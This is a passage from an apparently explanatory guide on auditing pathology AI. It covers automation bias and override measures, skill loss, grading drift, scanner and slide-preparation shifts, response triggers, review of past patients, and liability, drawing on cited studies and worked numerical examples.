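Audits should also calculate separate figures for each referring hospital, because hospitals may fix and process tissue before sending it. *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer*, a review, cites a study in which a prostate AI's specificity ranged from 87.5% to 97.6% across groups of slides from outside the development data. Per 1,000 benign samples, the AI would raise 125 false alarms at the lowest specificity and 24 at the highest. If a laboratory received equal numbers of benign samples from two hospitals with these rates, its combined false-alarm rate would be about 7.5%, which would be wrong for both hospitals. The combined rate could also stay at 7.5% while the AI's performance improved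 on one hospital's samples and worsened on the other's.

A laboratory chooses the slides in its reference set, so it can include 20 examples of a rare tumour even if it sees only a few each year, and slides from every hospital that sends it tissue. If a hospital changed how it fixes tissue last month, older slides won't reflect the change, so the laboratory also needs to test the AI on recent slides from each hospital.

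## How pathologists' decisions change and how an audit detects it

If the AI gives the same outputs on stored scans as it did last year, and neither the images nor the patients have changed, a shift in the discordance rate probably comes from the pathologists. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how pathologists diagnose or how readily they follow the AI. It takes four main forms, and an audit needs a different measure for each.

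| What pathologists do | What to measure | What the audit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow wrong AI outputs | Share of correct first diagnoses that they change to match a wrong AI output | Staged reads, reference diagnoses |
| Ignore right AI outputs | Share of right AI outputs that they override | Staged reads, reference diagnoses |
| Lose unaided skill | Accuracy without AI, year by year | Unassisted reads, reference diagnoses |
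| Grade differently | Share of cancers each pathologist puts in each Grade Group | Final reports, and unaided grades to help find the cause |

### Counting switches and overrides

In the earlier example, the laboratory's pathologists, working alone, would disagree with the AI on 100 of 1,000 biopsies. The AI would be wrong in 60 of those cases and the pathologist in 40. If the laboratory used staged reads in each of two years with the same mix of cases, it could count how often pathologists switched to the AI's answer each year.

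| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches from wrong to right | 30 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Switches from right to wrong | 20 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Final diagnoses that are correct | 97% | 95% |

In the second year the pathologists correct more of their own mistakes, but they also abandon 48 correct diagnoses, up from 20. They agree with the AI more often but are less accurate overall. Their first diagnoses were right 96% of the time, so they would have done better without the AI.

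An override occurs when the pathologist keeps a diagnosis that conflicts with the AI output. The overall override rate is easy to calculate but nearly useless unless the laboratory also knows when the AI was right. For example, two pathologists might each override the AI in 50 of the 100 disputes. The first overrides it in 50 of the 60 cases where it is wrong and none of the 40 where it is right, and finishes with 990 correct diagnoses. The second overrides it in only 10 of those 60 cases and all of those 40, and finishes with 910.

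In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian and colleagues had 20 pathologists score the HER2 stain on 200 breast cancers with and without AI. Override rates varied widely, and the pathologists who were more accurate on their own also made better overrides. If this holds generally, a pathologist whose unaided skill declines will also become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The study also found that the AI's measured accuracy depended heavily on which experts sat on the reference panel. Counts of good and bad switches must depend on the panel too, so if a laboratory changes its panel between audits, the counts may change even though the pathologists' behaviour has not.

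Even a busy hospital will collect these counts slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in right-to-wrong switches from 33% to 50%, the laboratory needs each period to include about 133 disputes in which the pathologist starts out right and the AI is wrong. At 60 such disputes per 1,000 biopsies, that takes more than 2,200 staged reads each period.

### Following wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 small images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative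 result.

The participants made their estimates without the AI, then repeated them at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI was a real model, and it made substantial errors on about half the images. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells.

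On average, the AI helped, reducing the typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But in 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, participants crossed the 25% line to the AI's side, and 29 of those switches were from wrong to right while 38 were from right to wrong. A split that uneven could easily arise by chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI did either net harm or net good at the 25% line.

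Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 switches as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% that a review found in other medical fields. The denominator is all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant was initially wrong. The risk of switching when a pathologist is right and the AI is wrong must therefore be higher. If there were 190 such estimates, it would be 20%.

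However, some of the 38 switches would probably have happened without the AI. A pathologist who estimates 26% one week may well estimate 24% two weeks later, and no group in the experiment made both estimates without AI. A staged read in a working laboratory largely avoids this problem, because the pathologist sees the AI output soon after recording the first diagnosis, so a change is less likely to have another cause.

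Time pressure did not make these switches more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under pressure, compared with 19 points without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases on each side and errors that varied so much, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

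The evidence that people lean on the AI more when rushed is better, because it uses nearly all the estimates. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance like this:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

A participant who ignored the AI would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives almost the same figures.

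That example also shows how people can go wrong without accepting the AI's answer. If the true figure was 20%, the participant moved only halfway towards the AI's estimate but still ended up on the wrong side of 25%. This is anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts towards a number they have seen. An audit of percentages or grades should therefore look for movement towards the AI as well as exact matches. It should also record the direction of movement, because the formula ignores it. A participant who moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI, would still score 0.25.

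More experienced participants relied on the AI less, although only two of the 28 had worked in the field for under five years. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so asking pathologists how sure they feel is a poor way to detect whether they rely on it too much.

A laboratory could check the effect of time pressure on its own pathologists by comparing how often they switch diagnoses on busy and quiet days. This would be more realistic than a countdown, since pathologists usually feel rushed by the number of cases waiting, not by a time limit on each case.

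### Ignoring right outputs

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) tested an AI they had built for biopsies of the larynx (voice box). Eight French pathologists sorted 115 slides into benign tissue, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia and invasive cancer. Each read the slides once with AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The mistakes went in both directions and included missed cancers.

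The pathologists made 312 readings of cancer slides in each round. They missed the cancer in about 54 readings without AI and in 35 with it. The AI had also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35. In five of the 19, the pathologists had found the cancer when they read the slide without AI, so they appear to have switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

But in 15 of the other readings, the pathologist diagnosed high-grade dysplasia although the AI correctly reported cancer. That is three times the number of misses that fit automation bias (five). In 12 of the 15, the AI displayed a high confidence score. An audit designed only to detect pathologists who follow the AI too readily would overlook most of the avoidable misses in this experiment.

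Pathologists were often wrong to override the AI on milder lesions as well. They disagreed with the AI in 32% of readings and corrected an AI error in only about 30% of those. In the rest, the AI was right or both were wrong. Many of the disagreements in which the AI was right involved the subjective line between normal tissue and low-grade dysplasia, where a mistake matters less to the patient.

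The 19 readings in which both the pathologist and the AI missed the cancer came from just six cases, with crushed tissue, awkward cuts or cancer growing beneath a normal surface. The AI had given all six a low confidence score. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues found that the less experienced pathologists still followed the AI, sometimes diagnosing low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. One head and neck specialist rejected the AI's low-grade answer and chose high-grade dysplasia, which was still wrong but less dangerous. This comparison rests on few readings, so it justifies watching inexperienced pathologists more closely but doesn't prove that they are worse at using AI.

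A laboratory can look for the same pattern by storing the confidence score that the pathologist saw and counting changed diagnoses separately for high and low scores. If pathologists abandon correct diagnoses as often when the score is low as when it is high, they aren't using the score.

Doctors also sometimes have good reason to ignore a correct AI output. The radiologist Judy Gichoya told Albert that doctors at Emory University largely ignored an AI alert for bleeding in the brain, because so many alerts concerned inpatients who had probably just had surgery. The bleeding was real but expected. Pathology has similar cases, such as a flag on a second core when the first has already settled the diagnosis. The audit should count these overrides separately from missed warnings, because they make no difference to the patient.

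### Why rising agreement is ambiguous

AI can make people agree even if they know very little about pathology. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, Solass, Desteffani and colleagues (2026) asked two breast pathologists and three medical students to score stains on 50 breast cancers by eye, then again four weeks later with AI. The students had no pathology training beyond a two-hour lesson.

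| Kappa within each group | By eye | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Ki67 (a marker of dividing cells) | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Pathologists, Ki67 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Students, HER2 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Pathologists, HER2 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The students can't have become experts in four weeks without further teaching. Most likely, they were all reporting nearly the same number from the screen. That number may well be right, since software is well suited to counting stained cells, but the study can't confirm it because Solass and colleagues compared the results only with the original clinical reports, which nobody re-examined. Several of the researchers work for Indica Labs, which makes the software.

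By contrast, *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* did use an expert reference standard. Fourteen readers graded 160 biopsies with and without AI, and their agreement with the standard was higher with AI (a weighted kappa of 0.87, compared with 0.80 without). In a second set of 87 cases, AI raised their agreement with an international panel from 0.73 to 0.79. With AI, the readers as a group also did better than the AI alone, so they can't simply have copied it.

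### Tracking agreement over ten sessions: FAMOS

These experiments compare people with and without AI, but they don't follow them as they get used to it. Luis and colleagues attempted to follow users over time in radiology with FAMOS, their monitoring service for chest X-ray AI, which processes images inside each hospital and shares only summary results. They tried it at two NHS trusts in the UK in a simulation that used old X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other.

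Each trust had four readers, two for each of two commercial AI products. Over three months, each reader reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions of 18 and either accepted or rejected the AI output. Accepting meant agreeing with every finding, so a product that lists more findings would tend to get more rejections. The readers saw the AI output from the start and never recorded their own diagnoses.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
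|---|---|---|
| Readers | Experienced reporting radiographers | Senior trainee radiologists |
| Working conditions | Dedicated sessions | Alongside clinical and on-call duties |
| Estimated acceptance at the start | 72% | 70% |
| Change in log-odds of acceptance per session | −0.010 (p = 0.72) | +0.074 (p = 0.020) |
| Readers who crossed the control limits | None | None |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of acceptances to rejections, so a rise of 0.074 per session increases that ratio by about 8% each session. At site 2, this raised the estimated acceptance rate from 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, or about two more acceptances for every 18 X-rays.

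Individual readers' trends varied widely around the group trend. In the CUSUM charts for site 2, one reader accepted more and more outputs and came close to the upper limit, another accepted fewer, and the other two showed no steady trend. The statistical model allowed readers to start at different levels but assumed that they all changed at the same rate, so its p-value probably overstates the evidence that other readers would show the same trend.

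Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the site 2 readers had developed automation bias or had learned, correctly, that the AI was reliable. They had no reference diagnoses, but every X-ray had an original radiology report that the readers couldn't see. Comparing a sample of early and late acceptances with those reports would have been a rough check, though not a substitute for expert adjudication.

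It is also unclear why the sites differed. The readers at site 2 were less experienced and had other work to do. Either could have contributed, but four people at each site are too few to separate the two effects.

FAMOS also tracked the images and the AI's outputs. At site 1, the service flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, medical devices or artefacts. One AI product triggered drift signals for three findings and the other for one. There are no such results for site 2, where the readers' behaviour seemed to change, because the platform had deleted that site's raw data after 30 days. Luis and colleagues, some of whom work for the platform's maker, Newton's Tree, recommend deciding in advance how long to keep monitoring data and archiving it automatically.

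A pathology laboratory can use a chart like this to decide whose cases to examine. If one pathologist's acceptance rate climbs for several months, the auditor can adjudicate a sample of that person's recent agreements with the AI and compare it with a sample from before the climb.

### Losing unaided skill

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from endoscopy. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

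A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational, and something other than AI may have caused it. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI usually raises the detection rate, so this suggests that fewer of the patients had adenomas or that working conditions had got worse.

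Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have looked less carefully when the AI was off, which would be just as bad for the patient but much easier to reverse than a lost skill.

The 2024 review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* treats whether pathologists lose skill when they use AI as an open question. It recommends continuous monitoring of laboratories that use AI, much as regulators monitor new drugs after approval.

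A single laboratory would struggle to detect such a loss from its ordinary cases. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90% requires about 430 cancers in each period, the same number as for the AI. A hospital that diagnoses 400 prostate cancers a year and withholds the AI from one case in ten would need nearly 11 years to collect 430 cancers for each period.

A fixed test set is quicker. Each pathologist could read the same 50 difficult archived slides every year without AI, with the slides relabelled and reordered each time. The laboratory should start before it introduces the AI so that it has a baseline. Scores may rise a little as people remember the slides, so a small rise would not rule out a loss of skill, and a fall would be more worrying. If a pathologist does well on the test but misses cancers in live cases read without AI, the problem is probably attention or workload, not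 skill.

### Changes in grading habits

Pathologists grade differently from one another even without AI. A 2021 Dutch study of 35,258 patients found significant variation in Gleason grading, both between laboratories and between pathologists in the same laboratory. Differences between patients could explain some of the variation between laboratories, but they are a less convincing explanation for variation between colleagues whose cases come from the same pool of patients.

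Pathologists disagree about HER2 scores as well as prostate cancer grades. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence in classifying HER2 status* cites one study in which pathologists' overall agreement on HER2 scores was 29% and another with 94%. The review gives the number of readers as one reason for such differences. If 15 pathologists each give the usual answer 92% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all 15 will agree on only 29% of cases. A laboratory that compares its agreement with a published figure should first check how many readers had to agree.

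Before AI, even the share of biopsies with cancer varied across the three English hospitals, from 55% to 76% in 2021, according to Browning and colleagues. Some of that variation probably reflects which men the hospitals chose to biopsy. A pathologist's own earlier results are therefore the better baseline for grades, as they are for discordance rates.

AI could make pathologists grade more alike, and a department's average can hide this. Suppose one pathologist used to put 45% of cancers in Grade Group 1 and a colleague put 25% there. After a year with the AI, both put 35% there. If they see similar numbers of cases, the department's overall figure hasn't changed, although some of their patients would now get a different grade. The English hospitals found no significant shift in their overall grades after introducing AI, but that doesn't rule out changes of this kind. Of the eight pathologists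 there who answered the final survey, three were concerned that the AI might influence their grading, three weren't, and two were neutral.

Figures for individual pathologists take a long time to become reliable. If eight pathologists share 400 cancers a year, each grades about 50. A pathologist who usually assigns Grade Group 1 to 35% of cancers could, by chance, assign it to anywhere from about 22% to 48% in a given year. Several years of data, or a shared set of slides that everyone regrades, would give a clearer result.

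Unaided grades help identify the cause of a change. If a pathologist's grades have changed only in cases where the AI was visible, the AI is probably influencing individual decisions. If unaided grades have changed as well, the pathologist has adopted a new habit, perhaps from the AI, or perhaps from a course, a new colleague or a revised guideline. If the grades of pathologists who don't use the AI have changed in the same way, the AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

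### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Explaining the AI to its users, the obvious remedy, has worked poorly in experiments. In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022) asked 116 pathologists and pathology students to grade 12 prostate biopsies without AI, with AI, or with AI and information about its accuracy and how it reached its answers. Participants were right 92% of the time with AI and 87% without it, but the extra information made no significant difference. According to CAP Today, the team recruited participants through an open Facebook group and didn't verify their credentials, so the result may not apply to practising specialists.

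Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues gave their pathologists a video tutorial and a written guide, but the less experienced ones still disregarded low confidence scores. They propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence outputs but didn't test one. It might work if such outputs are rare, but pathologists will soon learn to click through the alert if it appears in every third case.

Periodic unassisted reads are an established way to measure pathologists' performance, and nearly all these experiments depend on them. None of the experiments tested whether such reads also maintain pathologists' skills. The case for using them for that purpose is mostly common sense, since a pathologist who regularly diagnoses without help is less likely to forget how. They also add little work if the laboratory already withholds the AI from some cases for its audit.

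Test cases containing known AI errors would solve the problem of small numbers. If eight pathologists each read 17 slides on which the AI is wrong, they would make 136 decisions in an afternoon, about as many as the 1,000-biopsy hospital would otherwise collect in more than two years. The decisions wouldn't be fully independent, because everyone would see the same slides, but the laboratory would learn quickly whether pathologists notice the errors. Every adjudicated discordance from the audit in which the AI was wrong can become a test case. The laboratory should use only finished cases and never attach a false AI output to a patient's live case.

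If the AI is wrong on half the test slides, people will start to distrust it, which may have happened in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment. In daily work, a good product is wrong far less often, so pathologists have more reason to trust it. A fairer test would hide a few errors among many correct outputs, although it would take longer. The experiments by Rosbach and Bellahsen-Harrar show that real AI errors can expose over-reliance in pathologists. Neither team retested its participants, so the experiments don't show that repeated testing reduces over-reliance.

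Feedback is also untested in these studies. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues say they couldn't assess it because they had too few misread cases. Pathologists might have remembered the answers the second time, so improvement would have proved little. They suggest following pathologists from the start of their training through their first years of practice.

A laboratory that gives feedback anyway should show each pathologist the cancers they missed after dismissing a correct flag, the correct diagnoses they changed to agree with the AI, and the false alarms they rightly dismissed. Pathologists who are told only about the missed cancers will learn to accept more flags, including wrong ones.

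Some departments limit trainees' access to AI. At the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, residents have no login for the prostate and breast AI, because the department wants them to learn to recognise tumours without a heat map. Surgical pathology fellows, who are further along in their training, get access after six months. Senior pathologists do open the AI with residents and compare its output with what the resident thought. If the resident gives an opinion before seeing the output, this is a staged read used for teaching, and it lets the resident practise disagreeing with the AI with a senior pathologist present.

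The policy is reasonable, given the signs that inexperienced readers rely on AI more, but Albert's article reports no measured effect. It could also backfire if residents go on to jobs where they use AI every day and have had little practice spotting its mistakes. A training programme could measure the policy's effect by testing residents at the end of each year on two sets of slides, one without AI and one with AI outputs that include known errors.

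## What to do when an audit finds a problem

When the discordance rate jumps, the laboratory has to keep reporting new biopsies while it finds out what changed. It makes sense to do the quickest checks first. Someone should read the new discordances by hand to rule out misread reports or a new rule for sorting diagnoses. Then the laboratory can check the software by running its stored reference scans through it again.

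### From signal to cause

| What the audit shows | Where to look first | What stays unclear | Test that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scans give different results | Software | New model or new threshold | Compare raw scores, which only a new model changes |
| Stored scans give the same results, but the AI flags a different share of live cases | Slides, scanner or patients | Which of the three | Rescan old glass slides, then compare patients with the same diagnosis |
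| Pathologists' first diagnoses change, but the AI's outputs don't | Pathologists or case mix | New habits or harder cases | Have a reviewer regrade old and new slides, shuffled together |
| Pathologists switch to wrong AI outputs more often | Over-reliance | More trust in the AI, or more convincing errors | Give them the same test slides as last year, with known AI errors |

The cause of the second pattern is the hardest to identify, because a new scanner and a new group of patients can shift the AI's scores in the same way. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) propose a way to tell the two causes apart, which they tested on X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They estimate how common the disease is in the new images, draw a sample of older images with the same share of disease,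 and compare the two sets. If the difference disappears, the change in disease frequency explains it; otherwise, the images themselves have changed. A pathology laboratory that uses staged reads can calculate the share of cancers from the pathologists' first diagnoses.

A scanner change may be the cause of the problem even if the AI's flag rate is steady. With 250 mammography exams, a test of the AI's outputs detected only 25% of the scanner changes that Roschewitz and colleagues simulated, while nearly all the tests that compared the images detected at least 80%. They also warn that the wrong remedy can do harm. For example, if the AI flags fewer biopsies because fewer men have cancer, lowering the threshold to restore the old rate will mostly add false alarms.

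Sometimes two things change at once. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the performance gap on brain scans between new image acquisition and new human labelling. Shapley values average each change's effect over every possible order of the changes. Suppose discordance is 6% with the old scanner and old grading criteria, 9% with only the scanner changed, 8% with only the criteria changed, and 12% with both changed. The scanner adds 3 points if it changes first and 4 if it changes second, so its share of the 6-point rise is 3.5 points. The criteria account for the other 2.5. To get these four figures, the laboratory would have to scan one set of slides on both machines and grade it under both sets of criteria.

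### An invented case

In this invented example, a hospital reports 1,000 prostate biopsies a year with staged reads, and 6% are usually discordant. In early March, its CUSUM chart reaches the limit of 3 after 11 discordances in 80 cases, compared with an expected total of about five. In nine of the 11, only the AI called cancer, when the usual number would be about three.

A new scanner arrived in January, so everyone suspects it. The auditor reads the 11 reports and finds no extraction errors. A rerun of 200 stored scans gives exactly the old scores, which rules out a software change. Technicians then rescan 60 old glass slides on the new scanner, and the AI flags the same ones as before. If the scanner changed the result on one slide in 20, this test would have a 95% chance of showing it. Cancer makes up 40% of the pathologists' first diagnoses, as usual, so the mix of patients probably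 hasn't changed much either.

The remaining possible cause is how the laboratory prepares its slides. Eight of the nine biopsies that only the AI flagged were cut on one of the laboratory's two microtomes, the machines that slice the tissue, although each cuts half the biopsies. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. It is only a clue, because the auditor had already compared the cases by clinic, technician and stain batch, and each extra comparison makes a chance finding more likely. But an engineer serviced that microtome on 3 February, and it now cuts slices 50% thicker than it should, which makes them look darker.

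The technicians cut slices of the correct thickness from the eight blocks, and seven of the flags disappear. A tiny cluster of odd glands can be missing from the next slice whatever its thickness, so they also cut another thick slice from each block, and six of the seven flags come back. The hospital has the microtome adjusted and does not change the AI. A reviewer re-reads the two diagnoses that pathologists changed after the AI flagged slices cut on the faulty microtome. One goes back from ASAP to benign, and the urologist cancels a repeat biopsy.

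### Graded responses

A laboratory usually has to act before it knows the cause.

| Response | When it fits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Review more cases, including agreements | Cause unknown, no sign of harm | Takes reviewers' time |
| Return to staged reads | Pathologists follow wrong outputs, or the AI's accuracy is in doubt | Slower reporting |
| Change the threshold | Scores have shifted but still rank cancers above benign tissue | The old baseline no longer applies |
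| Suspend all or part of the product | The AI misses cancers it used to flag, or its errors reach patients | Pathologists lose its help |
| Return to the earlier version | The fault began with an update | The old version may not suit a newer scanner |

Suspending the AI can also harm patients. If it finds eight extra cancers per 1,000 biopsies, as in the earlier example, switching it off for six weeks at this hospital would mean missing about one cancer.

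Partial suspension is often enough. The product that Saraf and colleagues tested gave a higher grade than the experts on 47 of 109 cancer slides and a lower one on only five. A laboratory with that problem could hide the grades and keep the outlines. Saraf and colleagues also suggest that the software ignore a small patch of apparent high-grade cancer unless it exceeds a minimum area or confidence score, but they want this change tested on true high-grade cancers as well as on difficult benign tissue, because some small patches are real cancer.

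In the radiology framework by Cardoso and colleagues, if an individual output fails an automatic check, the platform withholds it from the clinician and alerts the manufacturer.

A laboratory can return to an earlier version of the AI only if somebody has kept that version running. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on AI that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, recommends running each new version in the background and comparing it with the old one before switching, and keeping the option to go back. If the product runs in the vendor's cloud, the laboratory needs this in its contract.

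### Triggers fixed in advance

The laboratory should decide what will trigger each response before it sees any results. Otherwise, a department may wait another quarter because it likes the software, or suspend the software after one bad week because it doesn't.

Published proposals describe what should trigger action but leave each laboratory to set the numbers. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, recommend a warning threshold that starts an investigation and a stop threshold that can lead to the product's suspension. Saraf and colleagues' triggers are rising numbers of missed cancers, more cases of major overgrading, repeated quality-control failures, and any decline after a change of scanner, stain or model. They note that their study did not validate a numerical threshold for discordance. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, asks for clinically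 meaningful thresholds. For programmes with little money, *Beyond overall accuracy* suggests keeping version logs, monitoring referral volumes, periodically verifying a random sample of cases, and setting escalation triggers in advance.

The 1,000-biopsy hospital could calculate its own warning and stop levels. It diagnoses about 100 cancers a quarter, and an AI with 95% sensitivity would miss about five of them. By chance alone, it would miss ten or more in about 3% of quarters, and 13 or more in about one quarter in 650. The hospital might set its warning level at ten misses and its stop level at 13. If sensitivity fell to 90%, misses would reach the warning level in 55% of quarters and the stop level in 20%. These levels would catch a severe drop in sensitivity quickly, but a moderate one like this would take longer to catch.

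An audit has to define its error rate as firmly as it sets the limit. Saraf and colleagues set a limit on false alarms of 5% "of the total cases" and report that their AI slightly exceeded it, at 7.3%. But that figure is a share of only the 41 benign slides, three of which were false alarms. As a share of all 150 slides, the three false alarms come to 2%, which is within the limit.

Each audit trigger also needs someone responsible for acting on it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found that monitoring was easier to act on when institutions had linked it to corrective steps and to people who could interpret the signals. The College of American Pathologists now encourages similar planning. Newitt (2026) reports in *2025 checklist* that the College's accreditation checklist has a new item on anticipating risks before they cause trouble, though for now the College uses the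 item only to collect data.

### Reviewing past patients

Once the laboratory knows there was a problem, it has to find the patients who may have the wrong diagnosis. The review should go back to the last date the system was shown to work, such as the date of the last good rerun of the reference set. If the cause lies outside the software, the date may come from a service log or a stain batch. If no record gives the date, reviewers can re-read random samples from earlier and earlier months until they reach one with a normal error rate.

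Suppose an update cut the AI's sensitivity from 95% to 85%, and the hospital noticed after two months. By then the hospital would have reported about 167 biopsies, 67 of them cancers, and the AI would have missed about seven more cancers than usual. If pathologists caught nine in ten of those unaided, the fault would be expected to cause fewer than one wrong report. Re-reading all 100 or so biopsies reported as benign would take 17 hours at ten minutes each, which is short enough to be worth doing. If the fault had lasted two years, the hospital could instead run a repaired version of the AI on the stored scans, then re-read the cases whose results changed and a random sample of the rest.

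*Histopathologic Review of Previously Negative Prostatic Core Needle Biopsies* describes how pathologists at the University of Utah re-examined biopsies originally reported as benign from men later found to have prostate cancer. Over five years, they found a false negative rate of about 0.68%. This kind of review covers only patients whose cancer has already been diagnosed, so it can't replace a search for every patient affected by a known fault.

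Most errors won't change treatment, but someone has to quickly identify the ones that would. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* cites a study of 3,251 prostate biopsy patients in which reviewers found 87 errors, only 15 of which would definitely have changed care.

If a diagnosis changes, the pathologist should issue an amended report that still shows the old diagnosis. If treatment might change too, the pathologist should phone the treating doctor before issuing the report. The Utah paper recognises a need to inform both the treating physician and the patient. The doctor is usually the best person to tell the patient, because the first question will be about treatment, but the laboratory should confirm that the conversation took place. The laboratory should also decide beforehand whether to write to patients whose diagnosis didn't change.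 Some incidents must also be reported to a regulator.

### When the finding concerns one pathologist

Figures for individual pathologists are easy to misread because each rests on few cases. In the earlier example, about 60 disputes a year start with the pathologist right and the AI wrong, or roughly eight for each of the eight pathologists. If every pathologist switches to the AI's wrong answer a third of the time, each has a 9% chance of switching in at least five of their eight disputes. The chance that at least one pathologist in the department will do so is about 52% a year.

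The first response should be to look at the cases. A reviewer who doesn't know which pathologist reported them can re-read them, and the pathologist can take the same test set as everyone else. *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones* recommends first reviewing a disputed case without knowing what happened to the patient, and judging it by the criteria in force when the pathologist reported it. That advice is for legal disputes but suits an internal review equally well.

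Audit reports should use codes in place of names, and each pathologist should be told their own code. If the figures lead directly to discipline, pathologists can protect themselves by writing vaguer first diagnoses or accepting more AI outputs, and either would make the data unreliable. Confidentiality can't be absolute, so the department should write down in advance what would move a case into a formal process, such as repeated serious errors confirmed by a blinded reviewer. A different person should run that process.

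### The legal risk of a recorded disagreement

An audit creates a record that a pathologist saw an AI warning and dismissed it. If the warning was right, a patient's lawyer will want that record. The evidence on how much such a record matters comes from radiology and from hypothetical cases.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain.

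| What the jurors heard | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The order of reading also affects how people judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up in which 282 participants judged a radiologist who saw no bleed on a scan the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. The second arrangement is a staged read, which gives the best audit data and may also give the pathologist some protection.

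American juries may not be alone in judging doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. When the doctor gave a non-standard dose, Americans rated the decision 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if it had recommended the standard one. German physicians, whose opinions carry great weight in German courts, also judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting the AI's advice, but German laypeople showed no clear difference. The case concerned treatment, which might seem quite different from missing a cancer on a slide.

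Deleting the AI output would be a poor defence because others can re-read archived tissue decades later, as *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* points out, and they could run an AI on it too. A short note of why the pathologist dismissed the flag is more useful, as are the local error rates that the audit supplies. In the earlier example, 28 of the AI's 580 negative results were wrong, or about 5%. In Puerto Rico, more than 90% of the cancer alerts led to no change, and a juror who knew that might more easily understand why a pathologist had dismissed one.

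Fear of lawsuits may lead pathologists to order stains and second opinions mainly to protect themselves. The laboratory should take legal advice before it starts auditing, because the law on whether a court can obtain audit records differs from place to place.

### Sending cases to the manufacturer

When reporting AI errors to the manufacturer, the laboratory should send the anonymised image, the software version and threshold, the scanner, the AI's output, and the reference diagnosis with a note of how reviewers reached it. A general complaint about errors gives the manufacturer little to work with. The manufacturer may then want to retrain the model on the discordant cases. Saraf and colleagues propose using areas that their AI wrongly labelled as cancer as training examples, provided that independent testing follows.

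Retraining on discordant cases alone can teach the model the wrong lesson. The 1,000 biopsies show why.

| | All 1,000 cases | The 60 discordant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer among cases the AI flagged | 388 of 420 (92%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Cancer among cases the AI didn't flag | 28 of 580 (5%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

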